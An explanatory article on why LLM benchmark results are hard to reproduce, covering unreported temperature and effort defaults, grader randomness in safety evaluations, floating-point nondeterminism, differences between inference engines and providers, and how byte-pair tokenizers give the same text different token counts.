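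The count of two depends on some fine judgments. The SWE-bench paper stated greedy decoding and one attempt per problem but left out the engine for its open model, and it got half marks. The paper for AgentBench, a set of eight agent environments, stated temperature 0 and one attempt, also left out the engine, and got full marks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that the AgentBench mark was a close call. Applying either standard to both papers would change the count. One auditor marked each paper once, and worked only from the abstract and the code repository for two papers whose full text had failed to convert.

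The twelve papers are also a small selection of famous ones that introduced the benchmarks, so their marks don't show how well later users of those benchmarks report their runs. But in both audits, the output cap was missing more often than the temperature. This omission is serious for reasoning models, whose developers have used caps that differ by a factor of eleven on the same exam. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements about settings.

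### Where a missing temperature comes from

Every run uses some temperature, even if the tester never chose one. The benchmark harness may have a default in its code, which it sends with every question. If the harness sends no temperature, the client library that puts requests into the provider's format may add one. So may a gateway, a service that forwards requests to many providers, if the request passes through one. If none of these sets a temperature, the provider's default applies.

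When a tester runs a model on their own computer, the inference engine, rather than a provider, supplies any setting the tester leaves out. It may use its own default or one from a configuration file that the developer distributes with the model. To find out which temperature a run used, a reader therefore needs to know the software at every step, and usually its version.

The defaults below differ enough to matter in principle. The four harness values come from Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA-Diamond implementations (about late 2025). La Rosa read the values for Llama, llama.cpp, OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, and the Gemini value is from Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. The last column shows the chance of drawing the most probable token in the earlier example, where three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0.

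| Layer | Software, model or service | Default temperature | Chance of the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, for models reached through a provider | 0.0 | 100% |
| Harness | OpenAI's simple-evals | 0.5 | 87% |
| Harness | OpenAI's gpt-oss script, run from the command line | 1.0 | 67% |
| Harness | Groq's openbench | 0.5 | 87% |
| Model's configuration file | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.6 | 82% |
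| Inference engine | llama.cpp | 0.8 | 73% |
| Provider | OpenAI, chat completions | 1.0 | 67% |
| Provider | Anthropic, messages | 1.0 | 67% |
| Provider | Google, Gemini 3 | 1.0 | 67% |

Two of the harnesses come from OpenAI, and switching from simple-evals to the gpt-oss script doubles the default temperature. The same Llama model could run at 0.6 on an engine that reads its configuration file and at 0.8 with llama.cpp's default. Defaults can also differ between one company's models, and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, lists 0.6, 1.0 and 0.0 for different ones. Developers' recommendations vary even more widely, and La Rosa notes that Mistral's model cards suggest 0.15.

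A harness also sets defaults other than temperature, such as the system message. According to Epoch AI, simple-evals puts a short system message ("You are a helpful assistant.") before the question for OpenAI's chat models up to GPT-4.1, a long one for Claude 3 Opus, and none for reasoning models. A paper that names the benchmark but not the harness leaves out the system message as well as the temperature.

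Software between the tester and the model can also change a value the tester chose. A compatibility note in a code repository hosted by Polymech describes client software that sets the temperature to 1.0 for OpenAI's reasoning models, which require that value, and keeps the user's value for other models. A tester who set the temperature to 0 for a reasoning model would have 0 in the configuration file but results generated at 1.0.

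Gateways make similar changes to the effort setting. Vercel's gateway offers a single effort scale across providers. On Gemini 3 models, it sends "low" as low and every other level as high, so a request for medium effort runs at high. OpenRouter's gateway ignored its "reasoning.effort" parameter on Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, so earlier comparisons that used the parameter to vary effort on those models ran every level at the same effort.

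Epoch AI ran into this kind of fault when it tested the same open models through many providers. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct effort level from OpenRouter for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, so all three levels performed the same. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut off replies before they reached the output cap Epoch AI had requested. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, so Epoch AI had to drop several providers with lower limits. A tester who checked only the settings in the request would have missed all these faults.

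Differences in unreported settings can have anything from a negligible to a very large effect on a score. On GPQA-Diamond, developers' published scores match independent runs despite the differences between harnesses. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss at high effort with different prompts and temperatures, the scores spread over 6 points, but repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. So for a strong reasoning model on this benchmark, a missing temperature probably isn't a serious problem. But the benchmark is small, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of 2 or 3 points.

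Agent benchmarks are more sensitive to the rest of the setup. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Scaffolds differ in their prompts, tools and sampling settings, and these figures don't separate the effects of each. The provider's interface also affects scores. On tau-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated user, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one that most harnesses use.

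### An unset temperature in a safety test

When a second language model grades the replies, it has its own temperature setting, which evaluators seem to overlook easily. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting such graders, notes that studies often name "ChatGPT" without a version, leave out the grader's settings, or give only part of its prompt.

One example is aisev, an open-source tool for testing the safety of AI systems, which the Japanese government's AI safety institute released free of charge in September 2025. Japan AISI (2026) describes it as a way to apply the institute's guides on safety evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

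The tool aisev uses a grader that gives each reply a pass or a fail. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that aisev calls this grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applies its default temperature of 1.0. Replies near the border between pass and fail then got different verdicts in identical runs. Disagreement on single items reached about 50 percent over 20 runs.

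That is close to the most disagreement possible with two verdicts, because the grader passed such an item about as often as it failed it. A single verdict on the item was therefore no more informative than a coin toss. A few items like this barely change an average over hundreds of replies. But as Tamba points out, a pass or fail in a safety evaluation may decide whether a developer can deploy a system. If the system has to pass every item and the verdict on one is random, it will fail half the time by chance. A developer who ran the evaluation three times and kept the best result would get past that item seven times out of eight without making the system any safer.

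Setting the grader's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts change less often between runs, but doesn't stop the changes entirely. Tamba tested this with 690 calls to models from two providers, across three capability tiers and five sampling configurations. At temperature 0, the verdicts on one or two of the seven borderline items still changed. This happened even with top-k set to 1, which removes random choice between tokens, so the model's token scores must have differed between runs.

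Tamba's seven items were borderline cases, so the results don't show how many verdicts in a full aisev evaluation are unstable or how often its overall conclusion would change. The results may also miss rare flips. If Tamba spread the calls evenly over the items and the study's seven test conditions, each item got about 14 calls per condition. An item that flips 5 percent of the time would then show no flips in about half of those sets of calls.

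Tamba recommends that harnesses report, alongside the score, how often the grader gives different grades to the same answer. This would work even for graders with no temperature setting. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already lack one, so testers who use them as graders can't choose a temperature of 0.

Leaving the grader at its default temperature does less harm if the evaluator records the value. In the safety study described earlier, Larsen states that the Claude 3.5 Haiku judge ran at the provider's default of 1.0 because the study set no temperature. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, ran at 0. The default of 1.0 may explain the inconsistent labels mentioned earlier.

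A grader whose scores vary between runs can still be good enough for ranking replies. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a grader score 30 replies for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The grader scored each reply five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a reply's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the rank correlation between a reply's average score and its true level stayed at about 0.88.

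This was a fairly easy ranking test because the replies came from three widely separated levels and averaging five independent scores removes more than half of the noise in a single score. The result supports averaging when a study needs to rank groups of replies, but it's less reassuring for a safety test that requires one verdict on one reply.

Graders can also change partway through a benchmark. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested twenty models on questions about company reports. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the first sixteen, and Opus 4.8 graded the last four with identical instructions. Spörer discloses the change, so readers know to be careful when comparing models across the two groups. Having both graders mark a sample of the same answers would show how much their grading differs.

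### When the recorded numbers have two meanings

A record can list the value of every setting and still leave the token probabilities uncertain if it omits the order in which the engine applies temperature and top-p. In the earlier three-token example, with a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.8, an engine that applies temperature first always writes A. An engine that applies top-p first writes A with probability 0.881 and B with probability 0.119. Over ten such steps, the second engine has a 28 percent chance of writing the same ten tokens as the first.

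Below a temperature of 1, applying temperature first concentrates probability on the leading tokens, so top-p keeps as many tokens as it would if applied first, or fewer. Above 1, top-p keeps the same number or more, including unlikely tokens that the other order would have removed. This is why the order made such a difference to Llama-3.1-8B at 1.3. At 1, temperature changes nothing, so the two orders give identical probabilities. La Rosa's comparisons at 0.7 and 1.0 showed differences of up to 4 points. Any difference at 1.0 must be due to chance, so the real effect at 0.7 may well be smaller than 4 points.

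La Rosa explains that top-k keeps the same tokens whether temperature is applied before or after it, because temperature never changes which tokens rank highest. For top-p and min-p, a record needs to include either the order or the exact engine and version.

Documentation sometimes shows indirectly whether top-p or temperature applies first. A March 2025 copy of Google's Firebase documentation gives an example with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a top-p of 0.5, the model drops the third token and then uses temperature to choose between the other two, so top-p applies first. The same page gives a default top-p of 0.95. A paper that reports only "temperature 0.7" for a model run with this default therefore omits a second setting that was active during the test.

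### Models with no temperature setting

A growing number of models do not let testers set the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* catalogues 205 models, 33 of which lack this setting. Several recent models from large developers also lack it.

According to OpenRouter's guide, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the same three settings, citing Google's July 2026 guidance. The most convenient overview for OpenAI's models is a table a user compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Moonshot AI publishes the restrictions for its own models.

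| Model | What happens to a temperature in the request |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, through OpenRouter | The request succeeds, but the value has no effect |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | The request succeeds, but the value has no effect |
| Gemini 3 | Users can change it, but Google strongly recommends the default of 1.0 |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | They generally allow no sampling settings |
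| GPT-5.2 at its default effort, "none" | The model accepts temperature and top-p |
| Kimi K2.6 | Users can't change temperature, or top-p, which is fixed at 0.95 |

Ignoring a setting is worse for the record than returning an error, because the harness may save "temperature 0" next to a score that the model produced at some other temperature. After an error, the tester knows that the setting isn't available. Schmalbach reports that Google plans to return an error in such cases in future Gemini generations.

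These restrictions also limit the choice between using one temperature for all models and using each developer's own setting. Evaluators can't test both Claude Opus 4.7 and an open model at temperature 0, because they have to accept the provider's setting for Opus 4.7 and can choose only the open model's temperature. They can set GPT-5.2's temperature at the default effort, but generally can't if they want the model to reason.

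A locked temperature helps reproducibility because two teams that test the same model on the same day can't accidentally choose different values. But outsiders may not know the value, and they have no direct way to notice if the provider changes it.

A model with a locked temperature can still give a repeatable score, provided the tester runs the measurement several times and reports the spread. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* measured how many identical items a model can count before it usually gets the number wrong. For nine models without temperature control, five repeats around that point had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 6 percent. Scans that started from short sequences varied more in the two models where they were repeated, and a single scan could be 20 to 30 percent away from the others.

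### When the default effort changes

Without a temperature setting, effort is the main way to influence how these models answer, and its default can change between versions. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request with no effort setting ran at high effort on Claude Opus 5 but runs at medium on Opus 5.5. A tester who changes only the model name in a script that sets no effort therefore compares Opus 5 at high effort with Opus 5.5 at medium. If Opus 5.5 scores lower, the cause could be the model or the reduced effort.

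Setting both models to high only partly solves the problem, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort level, especially at the two highest levels. Anthropic advises users to repeat their tests across effort levels instead of carrying over an old setting, and to leave room under the output cap for the extra thinking. A cap that was more than enough for Opus 5 could cut off answers from Opus 5.5 and lower its score.

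Users could turn thinking off on Opus 5 at effort levels up to high. On Opus 5.5 they can't, and a request to do so returns an error. A research group that had tracked Claude models with thinking off would have to end that series or start a new one under different conditions. Most comparisons would be more informative if researchers tested each model at several effort levels and reported the cost of each, rather than choosing one level that has the same name on every model.

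Defaults also differ between models on sale at the same time. Gemini 3.6 Flash uses medium thinking by default and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite uses minimal, according to EvoLink, a company that sells access to models. GPT-5.2's default is "none". A table of scores "at default settings" can therefore mix models that reason at length with models that hardly reason at all. Such a table is labelled accurately and shows what a casual user would get, but it doesn't compare the models under the same conditions.

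Even an accurate statement that a study used the default settings can become useless once the model is withdrawn. In *Need default temperature/top_p/top_k values for gemini-pro-vision model*, a post on Google's developer forum, a researcher describes trying to reproduce experiments with a model that Google had withdrawn. The researcher could no longer query the model for its default temperature, top-p, top-k and output cap, so asked whether anyone else remembered them.

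## If every decoding setting is recorded, will the run repeat?

The run often won't repeat, even with greedy decoding. Rounding can change the tokens' scores slightly from one run to the next, and this occasionally changes which token scores highest.

### How a rounding error becomes a different reply

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so a total can depend on the order of adding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

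Language models often run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which is so imprecise that the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives exactly 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

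Computing each token's score takes a long series of such sums, many with thousands of terms. GPUs, the chips that run the models, split a sum into parts and compute them at the same time. How they split it depends on the type and number of GPUs, the inference engine and the batch size, which is the number of requests the engine processes together.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the GPU's parallel threads, whose timing varies. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab disputes this common explanation in a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got results that matched to the last bit. But one row of a matrix gave a different result when processed alone than when processed with 2,047 others, because the software adds in a different order for small batches. On a shared server, the batch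 size depends on how many other people are sending requests, which a user can't see or control.

A small change in the scores affects greedy decoding only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64, so greedy decoding picked a different word. The temperature formula implies that the two scores in the first run were 0.125 apart. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step could have caused the flip. Every token after that was predicted from different text.

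Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that. The most common version appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8 percent of the time.

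### What a seed fixes

A seed fixes the random numbers that the engine uses to choose tokens, but not the tokens' probabilities. Suppose the engine draws a random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.48, and writes "know" if that number is below the word's probability. In the first of the two runs above, the probability of "know" is 0.4975, so the engine writes it. In the second, the probability is 0.4664, so the engine writes another word, even though the seed and the draw are the same. Greedy decoding doesn't use random draws, so the seed has no effect.

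Batching can also affect the random draw of each token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the standard sampling function is not repeatable when batches vary. The SGLang engine offers a replacement that computes random noise from each request's own seed, adds it to the token scores and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is as likely to be picked as in an ordinary draw.

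Providers that accept a seed may not guarantee identical outputs. OpenAI returns a code called a system fingerprint, which is meant to show when its servers have changed. If the seed, the fingerprint and the request all match, the outputs "will mostly be identical", according to the company's documentation as quoted in tianpan.co's *the deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026). According to the same post, rounding can have a larger effect in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. When two sub-networks have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one is chosen, just as it can change the choice between two words.

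### How far greedy scores move

In the NeurIPS paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding. They used two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes, for twelve configurations. In their best-known result, one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9 percent and its reply length by 9,000 tokens. The table gives standard deviations across the twelve configurations, in percentage points except for length. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with somewhat finer steps than BF16.

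| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | AIME'24 length, BF16 (tokens) | MATH500, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0.94 |

The 9 percent is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was wider. For twelve scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the highest and lowest must differ by at least six of the 30 questions, or 20 points. Random sampling on a test of this size gives a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points, so for this model a greedy run in BF16 was about as noisy as a run at an ordinary temperature.

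The two reasoning models write far longer replies, so near-ties have more chances to occur. The reply lengths may vary so much because a greedy reply that gets stuck in a loop can run to the output cap of 32,768 tokens. Researchers who claim to have shortened a model's reasoning could easily mistake this variation for an improvement.

FP32 removed most, but not all, of the variation. On MATH500, the Qwen-based reasoning model's twelve replies differed for 99.6 percent of the problems in BF16 but for no more than 6 percent in FP32. Even in FP32, the two reasoning models gave differing replies to 24 and 30 percent of the hardest programming problems. FP32 also doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and is almost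 as stable.

### Software that repeats exactly

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy keeps the 16-bit numbers but fixes the order of addition. The lab rewrote the three model operations that involve sums so that the order no longer depends on the batch. For attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens, engines often divide the work into equal pieces, and the number of pieces changes with the load. The rewritten version fixes the size of the pieces instead, so it always splits 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

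With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. An 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies with the vLLM engine's normal settings, 55 seconds with the first version of the changes, and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention step.

SGLang built on this work within weeks. In 50 trials per test with the same 8-billion-parameter model, its normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs where there should have been one, while its deterministic mode always produced one. LMSYS reports that the deterministic mode caused an average slowdown of 34 percent with the two faster of three attention methods, and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

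The first version of SGLang's deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes an example that uses one, and covers AMD and Intel chips as well as NVIDIA's. A seed set in a request now takes effect even when deterministic mode is off.

vLLM has a similar mode, which users turn on with a single environment variable. An earlier version of its documentation limited the mode to NVIDIA's H and B series. The current page, vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, also lists older NVIDIA GPUs, AMD Instinct chips and Intel chips.

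The mode doesn't always work on newly supported hardware. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a developer's account, describes a test that runs the same prompt through vLLM with and without a technique for speeding up generation. With the mode on, the two outputs should match, but they sometimes differed on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs.

Even a deterministic mode that works perfectly guarantees the same text only on the same kind of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes a system called ReproFuse, which builds every calculation from one basic operation whose rounding follows a common standard, so that different GPUs produce the same bits.

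### The same model in six engines

The choice of engine can matter much more than the batch size. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines against a reference, Hugging Face's Transformers library. They tested five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using temperature 0, a batch size of one, 16-bit weights, the same prompts and one type of GPU. They repeated every test with twelve seeds.

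Across the 20 model-benchmark pairs, the gap between the best and worst engines ranged from 0.1 to 16.6 points, with a median of 3.3. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the two models with the largest gaps. GSM8K has 1,319 questions here and GPQA-Diamond has 198.

| Engine | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.47 | 84.23 | 33.33 |
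| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 84.15 | 31.82 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 84.23 | 31.31 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 83.85 | 33.84 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 84.53 | 35.86 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 74.30 | 27.27 |

Pape and colleagues traced the low GSM8K scores largely to two defaults that a tester can correct, not to rounding. One is Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1, which applies unless the user changes it. Turning the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.67 points and Llama's by 1.67. The penalty may lower scores this much because a worked solution has to repeat numbers from the question, though it did not change the average of a third model, Qwen3 4B.

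The other default is an extra start-of-text token that Ollama puts before the prompt, even in the mode meant to leave prompts unchanged. Removing it raised Llama's score by 8.34 points and the DeepSeek model's by 7.35. LMDeploy adds the same token for the DeepSeek model, and removing it raised the score from 73.54 to 78.24, in line with the other engines.

Pape and colleagues removed one default at a time, so their results don't show what removing both would do in Ollama. For Llama, the two gains add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly the 9.9-point gap to the reference. For the DeepSeek model, they add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so removing both would match the reference score only if the two effects overlap.

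Excluding LMDeploy and Ollama, the GSM8K scores in the table lie within 0.4 points of each other for each model, so numerical drift hardly moved these averages. On the smaller GPQA benchmark, changing a single optimisation moved scores by up to 3.54 points, or seven questions, in no consistent direction. Turning off prefix caching, which reuses computation when prompts begin with the same text, raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 in llama.cpp.

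Thread timing can also affect the result. When two tokens have exactly the same score, LMDeploy picks whichever one its parallel threads happen to return. Making that choice predictable lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points. In vLLM, the GPQA scores of one 30-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 2.56 points over the twelve repeats. The engine handled one request at a time, so a varying batch size can't explain that variation.

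Runs with similar average scores can still differ on many answers. Some of Pape and colleagues' changes left a score unchanged but altered which questions the model got right. The choice of engine also affected reply length. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model's replies were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama than in the reference.

The order of the five models was more stable than their scores, and matched the reference in 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. This was a fairly easy test, because most of the models' scores were far apart. The exception involved two models with close scores. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by five questions in the reference but trailed it by one in LMDeploy.

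Pape and colleagues also checked whether researchers report their engines. They collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to find 9,018 that used locally run open models. Of these, 2,257 had no link to code, and only 820 of those (36 percent) named the engine in the text. The remaining 1,437, or 16 percent of the 9,018, had neither a code link nor an engine name.

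Code often doesn't show which engine a paper used either. The papers linked to 6,098 GitHub repositories. Pape and colleagues found that 460 had been deleted, were empty or contained only documentation, and another 1,778 had code but no list of the software it needs. The remaining 3,860 had such a list, though it may not give exact versions. Pape and colleagues counted about 200 engines, so a reader can't safely guess which one was used.

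### Models on someone else's server

When a tester sends questions to a provider, the provider chooses the engine, hardware and batch size, and can change any of them without notice. Sometimes it changes the model's behaviour by accident. The LessWrong forum post *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider might invalidate your...* (2026) cites Anthropic's announcement of bugs that affected Claude between August and early September 2025. Results from tests of Claude in those weeks may reflect the bugs.

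A gateway such as OpenRouter adds another unknown, because it can send each request to a different provider unless the user selects one. Providers may compress a model's weights to save money, and price is a poor guide to which ones do. According to the LessWrong post, the most expensive provider of Llama 3.3 70B served a compressed 8-bit version, while a cheaper one offered the original 16-bit weights.

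Epoch AI considers the provider the largest source of variation in scores for open models. Besides the faults described earlier, it found providers that returned empty replies or refused requests because of rate limits. Providers also had more trouble with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the established Qwen3. This is a problem for evaluators, who want to test new models as soon as they appear. How a provider splits a model across GPUs had only a small effect.

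More runs don't make these differences disappear. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025 exam 32 times through each provider and still found surprisingly large differences between them.

Differences between inference providers have affected at least one published finding. A NeurIPS 2025 paper by Arun Jose reported that reasoning models sometimes write illegible chains of thought. In April 2026, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist showed that legibility varied greatly between providers of the same model, even among those that appeared to use the same level of compression. Jose conceded that "bad inference setups" had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's conclusions lacked good evidence.

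Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, measured repeatability in a typical social-science task. They had eight open models label the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence, through OpenRouter and 33 providers. Depending on the model, 26 to 92 percent of the sentences received the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware, the task was perfectly repeatable at temperature 0.

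As with Larsen's refusal labels, the share of mixed results grows with the number of attempts, so the lowest figure doesn't mean that most labels were unreliable. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within single providers. Selecting one provider is still sensible, but it would leave most of the variation in those models' results.

Two differences could explain why local hardware gave a perfect result while Feynman's biography came out in 80 versions. A label is far shorter than a 1,000-token essay, so a near-tie has fewer chances to occur, and researchers who control a machine can keep its load steady.

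### When a good average is enough

One reply is that identical text shouldn't be the goal, because the average of enough runs gives a good estimate of the score despite rounding differences in individual runs. Yuan and colleagues first recommend sampling at a temperature above 0, running the test many times and reporting the average with error bars. They recommend FP32 for those who can do only a single greedy run.

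Their data support this for differences in batch size and number of GPUs. They tested the Qwen-based reasoning model on AIME'24 at temperature 0.7 in six such configurations. The six averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 16 runs per configuration and 0.4 with 64. In the earlier worked example, sampling noise alone would give about 1.3 and 0.7, so these results show no sign that any configuration was systematically better.

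Exact repetition can give false confidence. If an unlucky seed produces a score 6 points too low on a short exam, a deterministic engine will return that same score on every run.

Exact repeatability matters more when someone needs to know what caused a particular output. If an engine repeats exactly, a developer who has changed its code can tell from a single altered output that the change affected its results. If it doesn't, the developer may need many runs to distinguish a half-point drop in a score from noise. Safety researchers have a similar difficulty with rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in 1 percent of runs, they need 69 new runs for an even chance of seeing it again.

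An average also doesn't help when a decision depends on one verdict, as with the borderline items in aisev that changed between pass and fail at temperature 0. A tester could use a majority vote instead, but that changes the rule for passing and has to be part of the test from the start.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that is the same in every run. A thousand runs of the DeepSeek model on GSM8K would give a very precise estimate of about 62 percent in Ollama and about 78 percent in vLLM. Pape and colleagues point out that repeated runs measure the variation within an engine but can't remove a systematic difference between engines.

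Routing can create a similar error that changes over time. A researcher might test the original model on Monday and a new prompt on Tuesday. If the gateway uses a weak provider on Monday and a better one on Tuesday, the prompt will appear to help. A larger sample on each day would only make the false result look more certain.

Testers who run their own models can get both a precise average and exact repetition by making 64 attempts at each question in a deterministic mode, with a different recorded seed for each attempt. Anyone with the same software and type of GPU could then regenerate any single reply. At SGLang's average slowdown of 34 percent, about 48 deterministic attempts take as much computing time as 64 ordinary ones. Making 48 attempts instead of 64 raises the standard error in the 30-question example from 0.7 to 0.8 points.

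## Why does one text have several token lengths?

Before developers train a language model, they train its tokenizer on a sample of text. Each developer uses a different sample and slightly different rules, so the tokenizers end up with different vocabularies and split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Most tokenizers use a version of byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. Rico Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to machine translation in 2016.

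### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

BPE starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often. Suppose the training text contains "hand" four times, "sand" three times, and "band" and "an" twice each. The starting vocabulary is the 26 letters, and the developer wants 29 tokens, so BPE makes three merges.

The text starts as 40 tokens, one for each letter. The pair a-n occurs 11 times, n-d 9 times and h-a 4 times, and the other pairs are rarer. BPE joins the most frequent pair into a new token, "an", and then counts the pairs again.

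| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | Length of the training text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + n | 11 | an | 29 tokens |
| 2 | an + d | 9 | and | 20 tokens |
| 3 | h + and | 4 | hand | 16 tokens |

The vocabulary now has 29 tokens, so training stops. To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "handstand" starts as nine letters. The first merge turns it into h-an-d-s-t-an-d, the second into h-and-s-t-and and the third into hand-s-t-and, which is four tokens.

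A second tokenizer might learn from a text that contains "hat" four times, "hats" three times and "has" twice. Its three merges produce "ha", "hat" and "hats". Only "ha" appears in "handstand", which becomes ha-n-d-s-t-a-n-d, or eight tokens. The first tokenizer uses fewer tokens for "handstand" but more for "hats", which is four tokens under the first and one under the second. Which tokenizer produces fewer tokens depends on how closely the text resembles the data each was trained on.

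In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) ran a similar comparison on real text, training tokenizers with 50,000-token vocabularies on 48 megabytes of European Parliament proceedings and changing only the proportions of French and English. With no French in the training text, 1,000 French test sentences took about 1.8 times as many tokens as their English equivalents. The ratio fell to 1.17 when a quarter of the training text was French, and to about 0.75 when all of it was. Raising the French share from 25 to 75 percent reduced the French token count by only 2.3 percent and increased the English count by 3.8 percent.

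Many tokenizers start from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters, so they can encode any text in any script. An English letter takes one byte and a Hindi letter takes three. If a script is rare in the training data, few merges apply to it and its tokens stay close to single bytes. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compared seven tokenizers on two megabytes of text in each of 100 languages. On Hindi, the 2019 tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 averaged 1.7 bytes per token, less than one letter. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 averaged 9.3 bytes, or about three letters.

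### Rules beside the merges

Before any merging, a pre-tokenizer splits the text into segments, and merges can't cross segment boundaries. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) explains that pre-tokenizers usually find these segments by matching the text against a fixed pattern. Most patterns split at spaces, so even a common phrase like "of the" takes at least two tokens. A few experimental tokenizers allow merges across spaces.

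The pattern also determines how the tokenizer splits numbers. The year 2026 takes four tokens if each digit is separate, but two if the tokenizer groups up to three digits. Serval measured the effect of grouping digits while developing a tokenizer for French. Without grouping, the prototype used 8.7 percent fewer tokens than Tekken, the French company Mistral's tokenizer, on the 1,000 French test sentences. Grouping digits in threes raised this to 10.4 percent. A French-specific rule that separates "l'" and "qu'" from the next word raised it only from 8.7 to 8.9 percent.

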